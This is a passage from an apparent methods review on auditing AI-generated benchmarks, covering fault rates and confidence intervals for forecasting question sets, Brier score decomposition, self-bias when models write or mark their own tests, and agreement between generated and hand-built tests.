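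Removing the faulty questions that an audit finds also changes the set's fault rate. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026), which introduces a generated benchmark for search agents, notes that its fault rates describe the questions before this removal, and that measuring the released benchmark's rate would require a fresh sample. The same applies to Bench to the Future 2, for which Liptay and colleagues removed 82 of FutureSearch's original 1,499 questions. The remaining questions probably have a lower fault rate, but we can't tell from the original audit how much lower.

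### What three annulments in 100 can establish

The expert who resolved 100 random questions annulled three of them. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this that 3.9% of the full set needs annulling, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 8.4%. The estimate is above 3% because they use a *uniform prior*, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the audit. After finding *k* faults in *n* questions, the estimate is

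(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2),

which is 4/102 here. The interval comes from the corresponding Beta distribution, with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1.

The more familiar method takes the observed share *p* and adds and subtracts 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For three faults in 100 questions, that gives −0.3% to 6.3%, although a rate can't be negative. If the expert had found no faults, this interval would have had no width, whereas the interval from a uniform prior would still have extended to 3.6%. In simulations with 100 questions, reported by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the familiar method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a uniform prior or the Wilson interval, which gives 1.0% to 8.5% for three faults in 100.

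Bosse and colleagues compare their 3.9% with a historical annulment rate of about 8% on Metaculus, and conclude that their system's questions are at least as good as those curated by people. But 8% lies inside their interval. If FutureSearch's true rate were 8%, an expert would still annul three or fewer questions in about 3.7% of samples of 100. This is a fairly strong hint that the rate is lower, but it narrowly misses the usual two-sided threshold of 2.5% in each direction. The calculation also assumes that the 8% is exact, and neither the paper nor FutureSearch's summary gives a source for that figure.

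An auditor would need to check about 300 questions to distinguish a true rate of 4% from exactly 8% with 80% power, which would take about 65 hours at the expert's pace. If the auditor also had to estimate Metaculus' rate from a sample, they would need about 550 questions from each platform.

A larger sample still wouldn't make FutureSearch's questions comparable to Metaculus's. FutureSearch's questions all covered less than three months, while some on Metaculus stay open for years, which leaves more time for problems with their wording or sources to appear. For example, Metaculus's question about when an AI program will be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts was annulled with a community forecast of August 2032. Metaculus also has numeric and multiple-choice questions, and its forecasters can point out problems in the comments, whereas FutureSearch had only yes-or-no questions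 and one expert looking for reasons to annul them.

Annulment rates varied widely even within one Metaculus tournament. As reported earlier, Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the organizers had picked 100 of the 327, mostly at random, for professional forecasters to answer as well. Of those 100, 1 was annulled (1%), compared with 29 of the other 227 (13%). A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tournaments, so the organizers probably wrote, checked or resolved the two groups differently. A single annulment rate for Metaculus is therefore a poor basis for comparison.

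The audit also found four errors in the answer key. By the same method, the resolver's error rate is 4.9%, with an interval of 1.6% to 9.8%, so the paper's figure of about 95% accuracy is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 90% to 98%.

### Why raters rejected more than the expert annulled

The outside forecasters who rated 149 of the questions accepted 75.2%, called 16.8% trivial or otherwise uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Bosse and colleagues report the counts as 122, 25 and 12, which add up to 159. Since 75.2% of 149 is 112, the 122 is almost certainly a misprint for 112.

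Only the 8.1% figure is comparable to the annulment rate, because a trivial question still has an answer. The Wilson interval for that figure is 4.7% to 13.5%, which overlaps the interval for annulments, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

We should expect raters to reject more questions than a resolver annuls, partly because unclear wording causes trouble only if the outcome is one that the wording doesn't cover. For example, it may be unclear whether a video call counts as a meeting between Putin and Zelenskyy, but that doesn't matter if they have no contact. If 8% of questions are flawed and three in eight of those have an outcome that exposes the flaw, the resolver will annul 3%. About 70% of FutureSearch's questions resolved no, often because nothing happened, so many vague questions probably never caused a dispute. A single resolver may also follow one reading of the criteria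 without noticing another.

Raters also miss faults. The expert made two of the three annulments because the permitted sources never published the data, which is hard to predict from a question's wording. An audit should therefore include both ratings and resolutions, preferably of the same questions, so that the auditor can see how many rejected questions resolved without difficulty and how many accepted ones didn't.

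### Do stronger models score better?

Some questions, such as those about coin tosses, have clear, correct answers but don't measure skill. Bosse and colleagues therefore tested whether stronger models did better than weaker ones on FutureSearch's questions. They expected larger models to beat smaller ones from the same family, and newer models to beat older ones.

| Forecasting model | Model that did the research | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement |
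|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 |
| Always the base rate | None | 0.207 | 0 | 0 |

The models finished in the expected order, and even the weakest did better than always forecasting the base rate. The comparisons among the top three are the least confounded, because all three worked from the same research. GPT-5 Mini's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to GPT-5's research.

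The last two columns help explain the scores. To calculate them, Bosse and colleagues sorted each model's forecasts into ten groups by probability. Suppose group *k* has *n*ₖ of the *N* forecasts, their average is *f*ₖ, and a share *o*ₖ of the events happened. With *b* as the base rate,

calibration error = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²

refinement = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − *b*)².

For example, if the forecasts in one group average 65% but only half of the events happen, the group's calibration error is (0.65 − 0.50)², or 0.0225. If the base rate is 29%, the group's refinement is (0.50 − 0.29)², or 0.044, because the model correctly identified events that were likelier than average, even though it overstated their chances. Always forecasting the base rate gives no calibration error and no refinement.

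Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.045. About 0.031 of this came from refinement, meaning it was better at separating events that happened from events that didn't, and about 0.013 came from better calibration. The remainder is due to rounding.

A good calibration figure alone is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster can be well calibrated just by staying close to the base rate. When Liptay and colleagues tested four newer agents on Bench to the Future 2, the one based on Grok 4.20 Beta had the lowest calibration error, 0.003, but the worst Brier score, 0.165. Its refinement was 0.039, compared with 0.073 for the best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6. In both tests, refinement and Brier score rank the models in the same order, as an auditor would hope.

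The 95% intervals for Gemini 3 Pro (0.123 to 0.146) and GPT-5 (0.141 to 0.157) overlap, but a paired comparison is more informative. Bosse and colleagues used a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a new set of questions from the original, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores. Gemini 3 Pro came first in all 10,000 resamples, and GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini in 99.1% of them. These figures somewhat overstate the certainty of the ranking if questions were drawn one at a time, as is usual, because that method treats them as independent. Drawing whole groups of related questions, such as all those on Gaza diplomacy, would be safer.

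An auditor can also compare a model with itself at two levels of reasoning effort. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eight models with both standard and higher reasoning settings, and the higher setting won all eight comparisons. If the setting made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, although the comparisons weren't fully independent because they used the same questions. The same tournament couldn't clearly separate its ten best bots, so a question set may be good enough to detect large differences in skill but still too small for a leaderboard.

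### Does more research help the best model?

Scores can stop improving with skill, for example if the best model already finds all the useful information. Bosse and colleagues tested for this with the subquestion experiment described earlier. Extra research improved Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score on 500 questions from 0.141 to 0.132, and the improvement appeared in 94.4% of resamples. They call the improvement significant, but 94.4% is below the usual two-sided threshold of 97.5%.

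The gain came entirely from calibration. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while refinement got slightly worse, from 0.091 to 0.083. The extra research made the probabilities more realistic but didn't help the model distinguish events that happened from events that didn't. Adjusting the original forecasts without new research might have worked just as well. These figures are noisy, though, since the calibration error without the extra research was only 0.013 on the full set.

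The extra research was also two days newer than the original. Fresh news would normally improve refinement, so it probably wasn't the main cause of the gain, but the experiment can't rule it out. Rerunning the original research at the same time as the extra research would have made the comparison fair.

Liptay and colleagues avoided this problem by using saved web pages. They built a forecaster that combined several methods, including averaging repeated runs and forecasting related questions. It scored 0.119 on the same 1,367 questions, better than the Claude Opus 4.6 agent's 0.130, with improvements in both calibration and refinement, but it cost about three times as much. This is better evidence that more effort still improves forecasts on these questions, although Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted their forecaster too closely to this set.

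### Why separation isn't enough

A question set must separate strong models from weak ones to be useful for ranking them, but shortcuts in the questions can also produce this separation. Suppose two models are equally good forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.18, and the wording of a fifth of the questions gives away the answer. The stronger reader detects 80% of these hints and the weaker one 30%, and each scores a perfect 0 when it does. Their averages are then 0.151 and 0.169. This gap comes entirely from detecting hints, yet it is larger than the one between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.

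Strong models can also exploit hints in multiple-choice tests. A tool by Balepur and colleagues has three such models answer from the options alone. In one example, the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling, which requires relevant knowledge. The tool therefore also has the models guess the question, and it reports a shortcut only if they choose the right answer but guess the wrong question.

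Leakage can also produce the expected ranking of models, since newer models are often both more capable and more likely to have the outcomes in their training data. An audit should therefore include the shortcut classifier and leakage checks described earlier.

Faulty questions can also hide real differences between models. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, are invalid. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on the original test but second after other researchers had revised it. To find such faults, Truong and colleagues flag questions that models with high overall scores tend to get wrong and weaker models tend to get right. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions had clear flaws.

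This method needs more caution with forecasting questions, because the better forecaster often loses on a single question by chance. Removing every question on which it lost would exaggerate its lead. The auditor should use these losses only to choose which answers to recheck.

Liptay and colleagues' results show how hard these cases are to interpret from scores alone. They ran the Claude Opus 4.6 agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, and on 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. The agent may have lacked the necessary information or judgment, or the outcome may have been unlikely. Expert forecasters reviewed 130 questions on which the agent had done especially badly and found significant reasoning errors in only 24.

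### A short checklist

1. Finish editing the set, then draw at least 300 questions at random. Check extra questions from groups that seem risky, such as those on which the resolvers disagreed, and weight the results.
2. Have at least two people rate each sampled question for ambiguity and triviality.
3. Have someone resolve each question without seeing the recorded answer. If the two answers differ, have another person check the sources.
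4. Report annulments and wrong answers separately, with Wilson intervals or a uniform prior. If the audit leads to changes, draw a new sample.
5. Decide in advance which models should do better, and compare them on the same questions. Report refinement as well as the total score.
6. Test for shortcuts and leakage before treating the ranking as evidence of skill.

The recommendation of 300 is a compromise between precision and cost. If 4% of the sampled questions are faulty, the Wilson interval and the time needed at 13 minutes per question are:

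| Questions checked | 95% interval for the fault rate | Time to resolve them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% to 9.8% | 22 hours |
| 300 | 2.3% to 6.9% | 65 hours |
| 1,000 | 3.0% to 5.4% | 217 hours |

The separation test usually needs more questions, but not all of them have to be resolved again by hand. When Liptay and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini on 1,417 questions, the difference was 0.009, with an interval of 0.002 to 0.016. With that much noise, a set this size has 80% power to detect a true difference of about 0.010, and detecting a difference of 0.005 would take four times as many questions. Their claim that the set can detect differences of 0.004 could therefore hold only for forecasters whose answers are much more alike than those of the two Gemini versions.

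## When the model that writes the test also takes it

*Self-bias* is the advantage a model has on a test that it wrote or marks itself. For example, a model may write questions about subjects it knows well, or put a mistake in the answer key and repeat it when it takes the test. An audit that finds that stronger models score higher on a question set may still miss this advantage, because only one model has it.

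### Measuring the advantage

A model's raw score on its own test reveals little, because the test may simply be easy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. For a model *M* and a test *T*,

*r*(*M*, *T*) = accuracy of *M* on *T* / mean accuracy of the reference models on *T*.

The self-bias of *M* is then

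*r*(*M*, its own test) − *r*(*M*, a hand-built test).

Here is an invented example in which three models each write a test and also serve as the reference models:

| | Hand-built test | A's test | B's test | C's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 90% | 50% | 86% | 0.12 |
| Model B | 60% | 66% | 55% | 76% | 0.10 |
| Model C | 50% | 54% | 45% | 78% | 0.14 |
| Average | 60% | 70% | 50% | 80% | 0.12 |

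Model A has a relative score of 70/60, or 1.17, on the hand-built test and 90/70, or 1.29, on its own, so its self-bias is 0.12. Model B's accuracy is lower on its own test than on the hand-built one, but its test is harder for every model, and B moves from second place to first.

The measure assumes that the hand-built test is fair. If a model has memorized part of that test, its relative score there is too high and its self-bias looks too small. Yuan and colleagues found signs of memorization in two of their seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. The average self-bias is more reliable. When the same models are both generators and reference models, as in the example, their relative scores on the hand-built test always average 1, so one model's memorization doesn't change the average self-bias.

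### Wrong answer keys matter most

In their first experiment, Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write tests and take all of them. The hand-built tests were MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, or about 6 and 3.5 percentage points on a test with an average score of 60%.

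The team then tested three possible causes separately:

| Possible cause | Test | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | The model rewords hand-built questions but keeps the human answers | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Familiar subjects | The model writes the questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini rewords and answers them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answers in the key | The model's answers to hand-built questions become the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

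The three effects add up to more than the total, so they must overlap, but wrong answers clearly matter most. The figures for familiar subjects are the least certain, because o3-mini replaced human annotators and may share some of the tested models' mistakes.

A wrong answer key favors the model that wrote it over models that answer correctly. If the model records Sydney as the capital of Australia, it gets the point for repeating that answer, while a model that answers Canberra doesn't.

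Yuan and colleagues also prove that models agree with their own keys more than with each other's, on average. With two models, suppose one gives answer *y* with probability *p*(*y*) and the other with probability *q*(*y*). Each matches its own key with probability Σ*p*² or Σ*q*², and they match each other's with probability Σ*pq*. The average of the first two exceeds the third by

½ Σ (*p*(*y*) − *q*(*y*))²,

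which is never negative. If one model answers Canberra 80% of the time, the other does so 40% of the time, and both otherwise answer Sydney, they match their own keys 60% of the time on average and each other's 44%.

### Mixing generators

The team's system for reducing self-bias, also called SILENCER, makes three corrections to individual questions. The generators pool their lists of topics, a randomly chosen generator rewords each question, and the original generator reconsiders its answer after reading the others' answers and reasoning. The system then combines questions from all the generators, taking more from the ones whose own tests give results close to the combined test's.

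| Version of the test | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| With the three corrections | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| Corrections and an equal mix of generators | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Corrections and a weighted mix | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Most of the improvement comes from mixing. Wrong answers were the main cause of the self-bias in mathematics, but reconsidering the answers on its own lowered that bias only from 0.121 to 0.111. The original generator still chose the final answers, and the share of correct answers, as judged by o3-mini, rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

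Adding generators reduces self-bias more than adding questions does. With a weighted mix, self-bias fell from 0.030 with three generators to 0.005 with seven. Increasing the number of questions per subtask from 50 to 200 reduced it only from 0.014 to 0.011 with a weighted mix, and left it at about 0.021 with an equal mix.

Mixing questions from several models works partly by giving every generator a similar advantage. Suppose three models each write a third of a test and gain 9 percentage points on their own third. Each gains 3 points overall, which cancels out when we compare them with each other. But all three still have a 3-point lead over an equally good model that wrote none of the questions.

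### Writing the test and marking it

A translation or an essay has no simple answer key, so the model that writes the test often marks the responses too. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated the two roles using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The models translated texts from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo into English, 200 per language.

The table below gives each model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. Rank 1 is best, so a negative number means the model ranks higher on its own test.

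| Who wrote the texts | Who marked the translations | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | MetricX-QE, a separate scoring model | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| People | The model | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| The model | The model | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because all three models showed significantly more bias when they did both jobs than when they only wrote. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed more bias when marking human-written texts than when doing both jobs. Although the comparison is not exact because the texts were different, it shows that we can't simply add the two biases.

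When the models did both jobs, each one ranked itself first:

| Average rank of | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Claude ranked first on its own test and last on the tests written by Gemini and GPT-4.1. Last place isn't necessarily its correct rank, because those tests also favor the models that wrote them, which pushes Claude down. That self-bias probably accounts for some of Claude's −0.55.

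A model's advantage on texts it wrote seems to come partly from repetitive text. In Aymara and Bemba, about 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases many times. One Aymara text about cell phones kept repeating the word "lurawinak", yet Gemini translated it into a sensible paragraph without the repetition. Gemini usually failed to remove such repetition, but it succeeded somewhat more often on its own texts than the other models did.

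More varied texts reduced self-bias somewhat. Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most repetitive of each model's 200 texts with the 50 most varied. When MetricX-QE did the scoring, self-bias shrank from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and it disappeared for Claude. When the models did the scoring themselves, self-bias was still smaller on the varied texts for Gemini and Claude, but there was no clear difference for GPT-4.1.

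The team also tried open-ended chat, using the format of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Each model wrote prompts and scored all three models' answers from 1 to 6. With prompts in Bemba, self-bias ranged from −0.18 to −0.39. In English and Korean, it was near zero for Gemini and Claude. GPT-4.1's was about −0.2 in all three languages, so Xu and colleagues' description of self-bias as near zero in English and Korean doesn't fit that model. Most benchmarks are in English, so their self-bias is probably smaller than the translation results suggest, but they may still have some.

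### When selection works against the generator

In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, Yoa, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found no consistent self-bias. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote 700 questions about flaws in a text, such as a sentence that contradicts the rest. On each model's questions, a model from another developer scored best.

However, the selection process put the generator at a disadvantage. If the generator answered its own question correctly, it wrote a harder version, and it normally stopped once it got one wrong. The final test therefore contained many questions chosen because the generator had failed them.

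Yoa and colleagues also report scores on the initial versions of the questions, which allow a rough check. On the initial versions of their own tests, the four generators scored 1.2 percentage points above the four-model average, and GPT-4o and Llama each came first. On the final versions, the generators scored 0.4 points below average. These differences are small, but they suggest that the selection may have hidden a slight self-bias.

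In another run, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the questions, GPT-4o checked them, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's failures determined which ones to keep. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4.4 points lower than on the tests where one model did all three jobs, the largest drop of any model listed, while GPT-4o scored 1.6 points higher. This is only one run, but it is weak evidence that checking the questions can also give a model an advantage.

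### Forecasting questions

Nobody seems to have measured self-bias on forecasting questions. It is probably smaller than on tests with generated answer keys, because the answers come from real events, such as a central bank raising its interest rate, rather than from the model that wrote the questions.

The resolver can still make mistakes, and a forecaster based on the same model may share them. In FutureSearch's test, Gemini 3 Pro resolved most of the questions and had the best Brier score, 0.015 ahead of GPT-5. Suppose 4% of the recorded answers are wrong, in line with the expert's audit, and Gemini gave those answers a probability of 80% while GPT-5 gave them 50%. Gemini's squared error on these questions would be 0.04, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5, which would give Gemini an advantage of about 0.008 in the overall score. Even this rather extreme case explains only about half of the lead.

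The generator also chooses the topics and wording. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who knows a question set came from news articles can predict its answers much better. A model might have a similar advantage on questions that reflect its own writing habits, even if nobody tells it who wrote them.

Other choices put the generator at a disadvantage. FutureSearch told its question-refining agent to choose the most uncertain thresholds. Suppose a generator picks thresholds for which it would forecast 50%, but the true chance is 30% for half of the questions and 70% for the other half. The generator has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on its own questions, while a rival that forecasts the true chances gets 0.21, which is better. Self-bias on forecasting questions could therefore be negative.

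Bosse and colleagues don't name the model that wrote and verified FutureSearch's questions. If their list of models is complete, it was GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which were also tested on the questions. The only other model listed, Gemini 3 Pro, came out too late to have been used.

In a fairly simple direct test, two models from different developers would write questions from the same seeds, and both would forecast all of them. A model from a third developer would resolve the questions. If each model has an advantage of 0.01 in Brier score on its own questions, detecting it with 80% power would take about 700 questions from each. This estimate uses the variation between the two Gemini versions that Liptay and colleagues compared. Models from different developers probably disagree more, so the test may need more questions.

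### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Extra cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mix several generators | About 30% more tokens for the whole SILENCER system | Strong for tests with answer keys |
| Leave the generator out of the ranking | None, but the generator gets no fair score | Indirect |
| Use human-written questions | Low if they already exist, otherwise high | Removes the writing bias by design |
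| Use a marker from another developer | Little | Good for translation |

The easiest remedy is to exclude the generator from the models being tested. Xu and colleagues had their three models rank translations by three weaker open-weight models, and all three rankings were the same. But a model closely related to the generator may still have some of its advantage, because models from the same developer tend to make similar mistakes.

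Human-written seeds limit the model's influence on the test less than human-written questions do, because a model still decides what to ask about each seed. Prediction markets supply questions written by people. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) takes 150 from Polymarket and Kalshi, although a language model still removes those with vague rules or outcomes that are hard to verify. FABench keeps Polymarket's wording too, but only for 33 of its 287 questions.

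If a test needs new questions, the builder can limit the generator's choices. *SOMA* (2026), a test of video understanding, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate questions and also evaluates it on them. Gemini only fills in fixed templates, and rules derive the answers from existing labels. The builders also remove questions that Gemini and at least one other model can answer without the video. Wang and colleagues' templates limit the generator in a similar way for questions about scheduled releases, but questions about one-off events require giving the generator more freedom.

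Changing the marker can greatly change the measured self-bias. Claude's was −0.55 on its own texts when it did the marking and −0.09 when MetricX-QE did. Another chatbot used as the marker may favor its own answers, so the marker should not be one of the models being ranked.

For forecasting questions, the best approach is probably to use three generators from different developers and record which one wrote each question. The builder can then compare any two generators on the questions the third wrote. If each generator writes 500 questions, each comparison uses only 500 of the 1,500, so these comparisons are better as a check on the full ranking than as a replacement for it.

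## Whether generated tests rank models as hand-built ones do

A generated test can be free of self-bias and still measure something different from a hand-built one. Whether it can replace the hand-built test depends on whether its questions are valid and equally hard, and whether it ranks models in the same order. A test can meet some of these criteria but not others. A hundred simple sums would make a valid test, but every good model would get full marks. A test that is much easier than the original may still rank models correctly, which is enough for someone who only wants to pick the best one.

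### Measuring agreement between two tests

Suppose five models take both tests, with these invented scores:

| Model | Hand-built test | Generated test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% |
| B | 65% | 82% |
| C | 60% | 76% |
| D | 55% | 80% |
| E | 40% | 62% |

The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. For scores *x* and *y* with averages *x̄* and *ȳ*, it is

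Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²),

which is 0.95 here. A value of 1 would mean that the scores lie exactly on a rising line. The *rank correlation* (Spearman's version) uses only the order. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, and there are *n* models without ties, it is

1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Only C and D swap places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the rank correlation is 0.9.

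The generated test is easier, with an average score of 78% compared with 60% on the hand-built test. Neither correlation reflects this difference, because adding the same amount to every score leaves both unchanged.

Both correlations are high mainly because A is far better than the other models and E far worse, so almost any sensible test would put A first and E last. For B, C and D alone, the Pearson correlation is 0.33 and the rank correlation is 0.5. Someone choosing among those three would learn little from the generated test, despite the correlation of 0.95 across all five.

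Bommarito saw something similar in SHELF, the set of generated documents with assigned subjects and genres. The rank correlation between the subject and genre tasks was only 0.450 for the first nine models to finish, which were mostly cheap ones, but 0.815 for all 24. The wider range of ability may explain only part of the increase, because nine models also give a noisier estimate than 24.

### Two reading tests recreated by GPT-4 Turbo

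Gill and colleagues examined validity, difficulty and ranking together. Besides DROP, the numerical reading test, they had GPT-4 Turbo recreate part of CondaQA, which tests whether a reader understands negation. Both tests use Wikipedia passages. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could still use the guitar.

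The instructions for the original human writers worked poorly as prompts, so the team wrote new ones that broke the task into steps. For CondaQA, the model had to identify what the passage negated and work out what followed from it before writing a question. It wrote eight questions per passage, and separate model calls each checked them for one fault. The team kept the first question that passed every check.

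One of the researchers judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid, in samples of 100 or slightly more. In an earlier trial, the final DROP prompt had produced 16 valid questions out of 16. A prompt with a true rate of 88.7% would do this about 15% of the time. Since the team had also tried many prompts, 16 questions are too few to approve one.

Sixteen language researchers then compared 63 generated questions with human-written ones. They preferred the generated question in 19 pairs and the human one in 16, and had no preference in 28. Among pairs where both the rater and one of the authors considered the generated question valid, raters preferred the generated question in 15 and the human one in 4. But this filter removes weak generated questions without removing weak human ones. Gill and colleagues think the generated questions did well because they were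 simpler and followed the guidelines more closely.

Five models then took both versions of each test. The CondaQA scores are percentages of correct answers, and the DROP scores measure word overlap with the correct answer on a 100-point scale.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
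| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, by 17 to 24 points on DROP. However, the human-written DROP sample was unusually hard. When Gill and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test, it scored 83.1, almost the same as on the generated questions, so the generated questions may not have been much easier than DROP as a whole. DROP's creators had also accepted only questions that an older model couldn't answer, while the generated questions went through no such filter.

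The models rank in the same order on the generated and human-written versions of DROP. On CondaQA, the rank correlation is −0.3, because GPT-4o goes from last place to first. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

The CondaQA result is weak evidence for this. A score based on about 58 questions has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, and three of the models are within 3 points of each other on the human version. The models may also have answered different sets of questions. On the human version, the percentages for Llama, o3-mini and Qwen match whole numbers of correct answers out of 58, but those for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o match only if the total was 43. Without GPT-4o, the rank correlation rises to 0.4.

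CondaQA also has a stricter score, which requires a model to answer the same question correctly for all four versions of a passage. On this score, Llama fell from first place with 51.2% to last with 36.4%. Chance could also explain much of that drop, because each version of the test has only 43 or 44 groups of passages.

The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions, and a current model might well write harder ones. But newer models also handle machine-written text better than human-written text in at least one related task. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four AI judges marked 224 mathematics answers by real high-school students and 224 by models imitating students. All four judges were more accurate on the imitations. Gemini 3 Pro's mean squared error was 1.24 on the imitations and 2.96 on the real answers, and Qwen 3.5 Plus's was 1.42 and 2.67. These two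 models therefore swapped first and second place between the two sets, while GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed third and fourth.

### Better agreement across 13 models

Majurski and Matuszek found much closer agreement. They took passages from 12 hand-built question sets, had models write new questions about them, and compared 13 models' scores on the human and generated questions. The results for multiple-choice tests depended heavily on the generator:

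| Generator | Correlation of accuracies | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.823 | 0.923 |
| Five generators combined | 0.743 | 0.907 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.578 | 0.797 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.276 | 0.753 |

GPT-4.1 mini put so much detail into its questions that every model scored near 100%, which left few differences between models to compare with the human test. But more capable generators don't always produce tests that agree better with the human one. GPT-4.1 did worse than the much smaller Gemma 3 27B, which had correlations of 0.733 and 0.885.

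The accuracy correlation treats each model's score on each of the 12 sets as a separate point, so it depends partly on whether the same sets are hard in both versions. The rank correlation uses each model's average over all 12 sets. Averaging removes much of the noise, which probably helps explain why the rank correlation is higher. The rank correlation was lower for open-ended questions, at 0.610 for the combined generators.

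Llama 4 Maverick had reworded most of the human-written questions in this comparison so that they made sense without the passage, and a model had written most of the wrong answer options. Maverick was also the best multiple-choice generator, perhaps partly because it had made the two tests more alike. Majurski and Matuszek report that using two other models for the rewording made little difference, so this similarity is probably not the main reason the two tests agree.

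In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, Majurski and Matuszek recreated six subjects of MMLU-Pro from free textbooks without using the original questions. Models' accuracy on the recreated test correlated with their accuracy on the real MMLU-Pro at 0.78, and the rank correlation was 0.83. This is better evidence that a generated test can rank models correctly, although the models varied widely, from one with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. Majurski and Matuszek say their method isn't yet suitable for the most capable models.

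### When the ranking depends on what is compared

A company that builds a chatbot for its own documents has to choose a language model and a way to find the relevant passages. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested whether generated questions are a good guide to these choices. The study used two public question sets and two sets of real questions that users asked an internal chatbot at the software company Pegasystems. For each set, GPT-4o wrote 100 new questions from the underlying documents.

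They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the earlier five-model example, the tests agree on nine of the ten pairs, so the correlation is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8.

Van Elburg and colleagues found that generated and human questions produced mostly similar rankings of four ways of retrieving passages. The average correlation was 0.84 when they scored answers with BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference answer, and 0.67 with two other measures. For five language models, however, the rankings differed substantially, and some were closer to reversed than to the same.

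Agreement on retrieval was easier to achieve because three of the four settings differed only in how many passages the language model received (one, five or ten), and more passages usually helped on both tests. The five language models also differed in style, which can matter as much as accuracy when the score depends on similarity to a reference answer. Self-bias may have contributed too, since GPT-4o was one of the five models.

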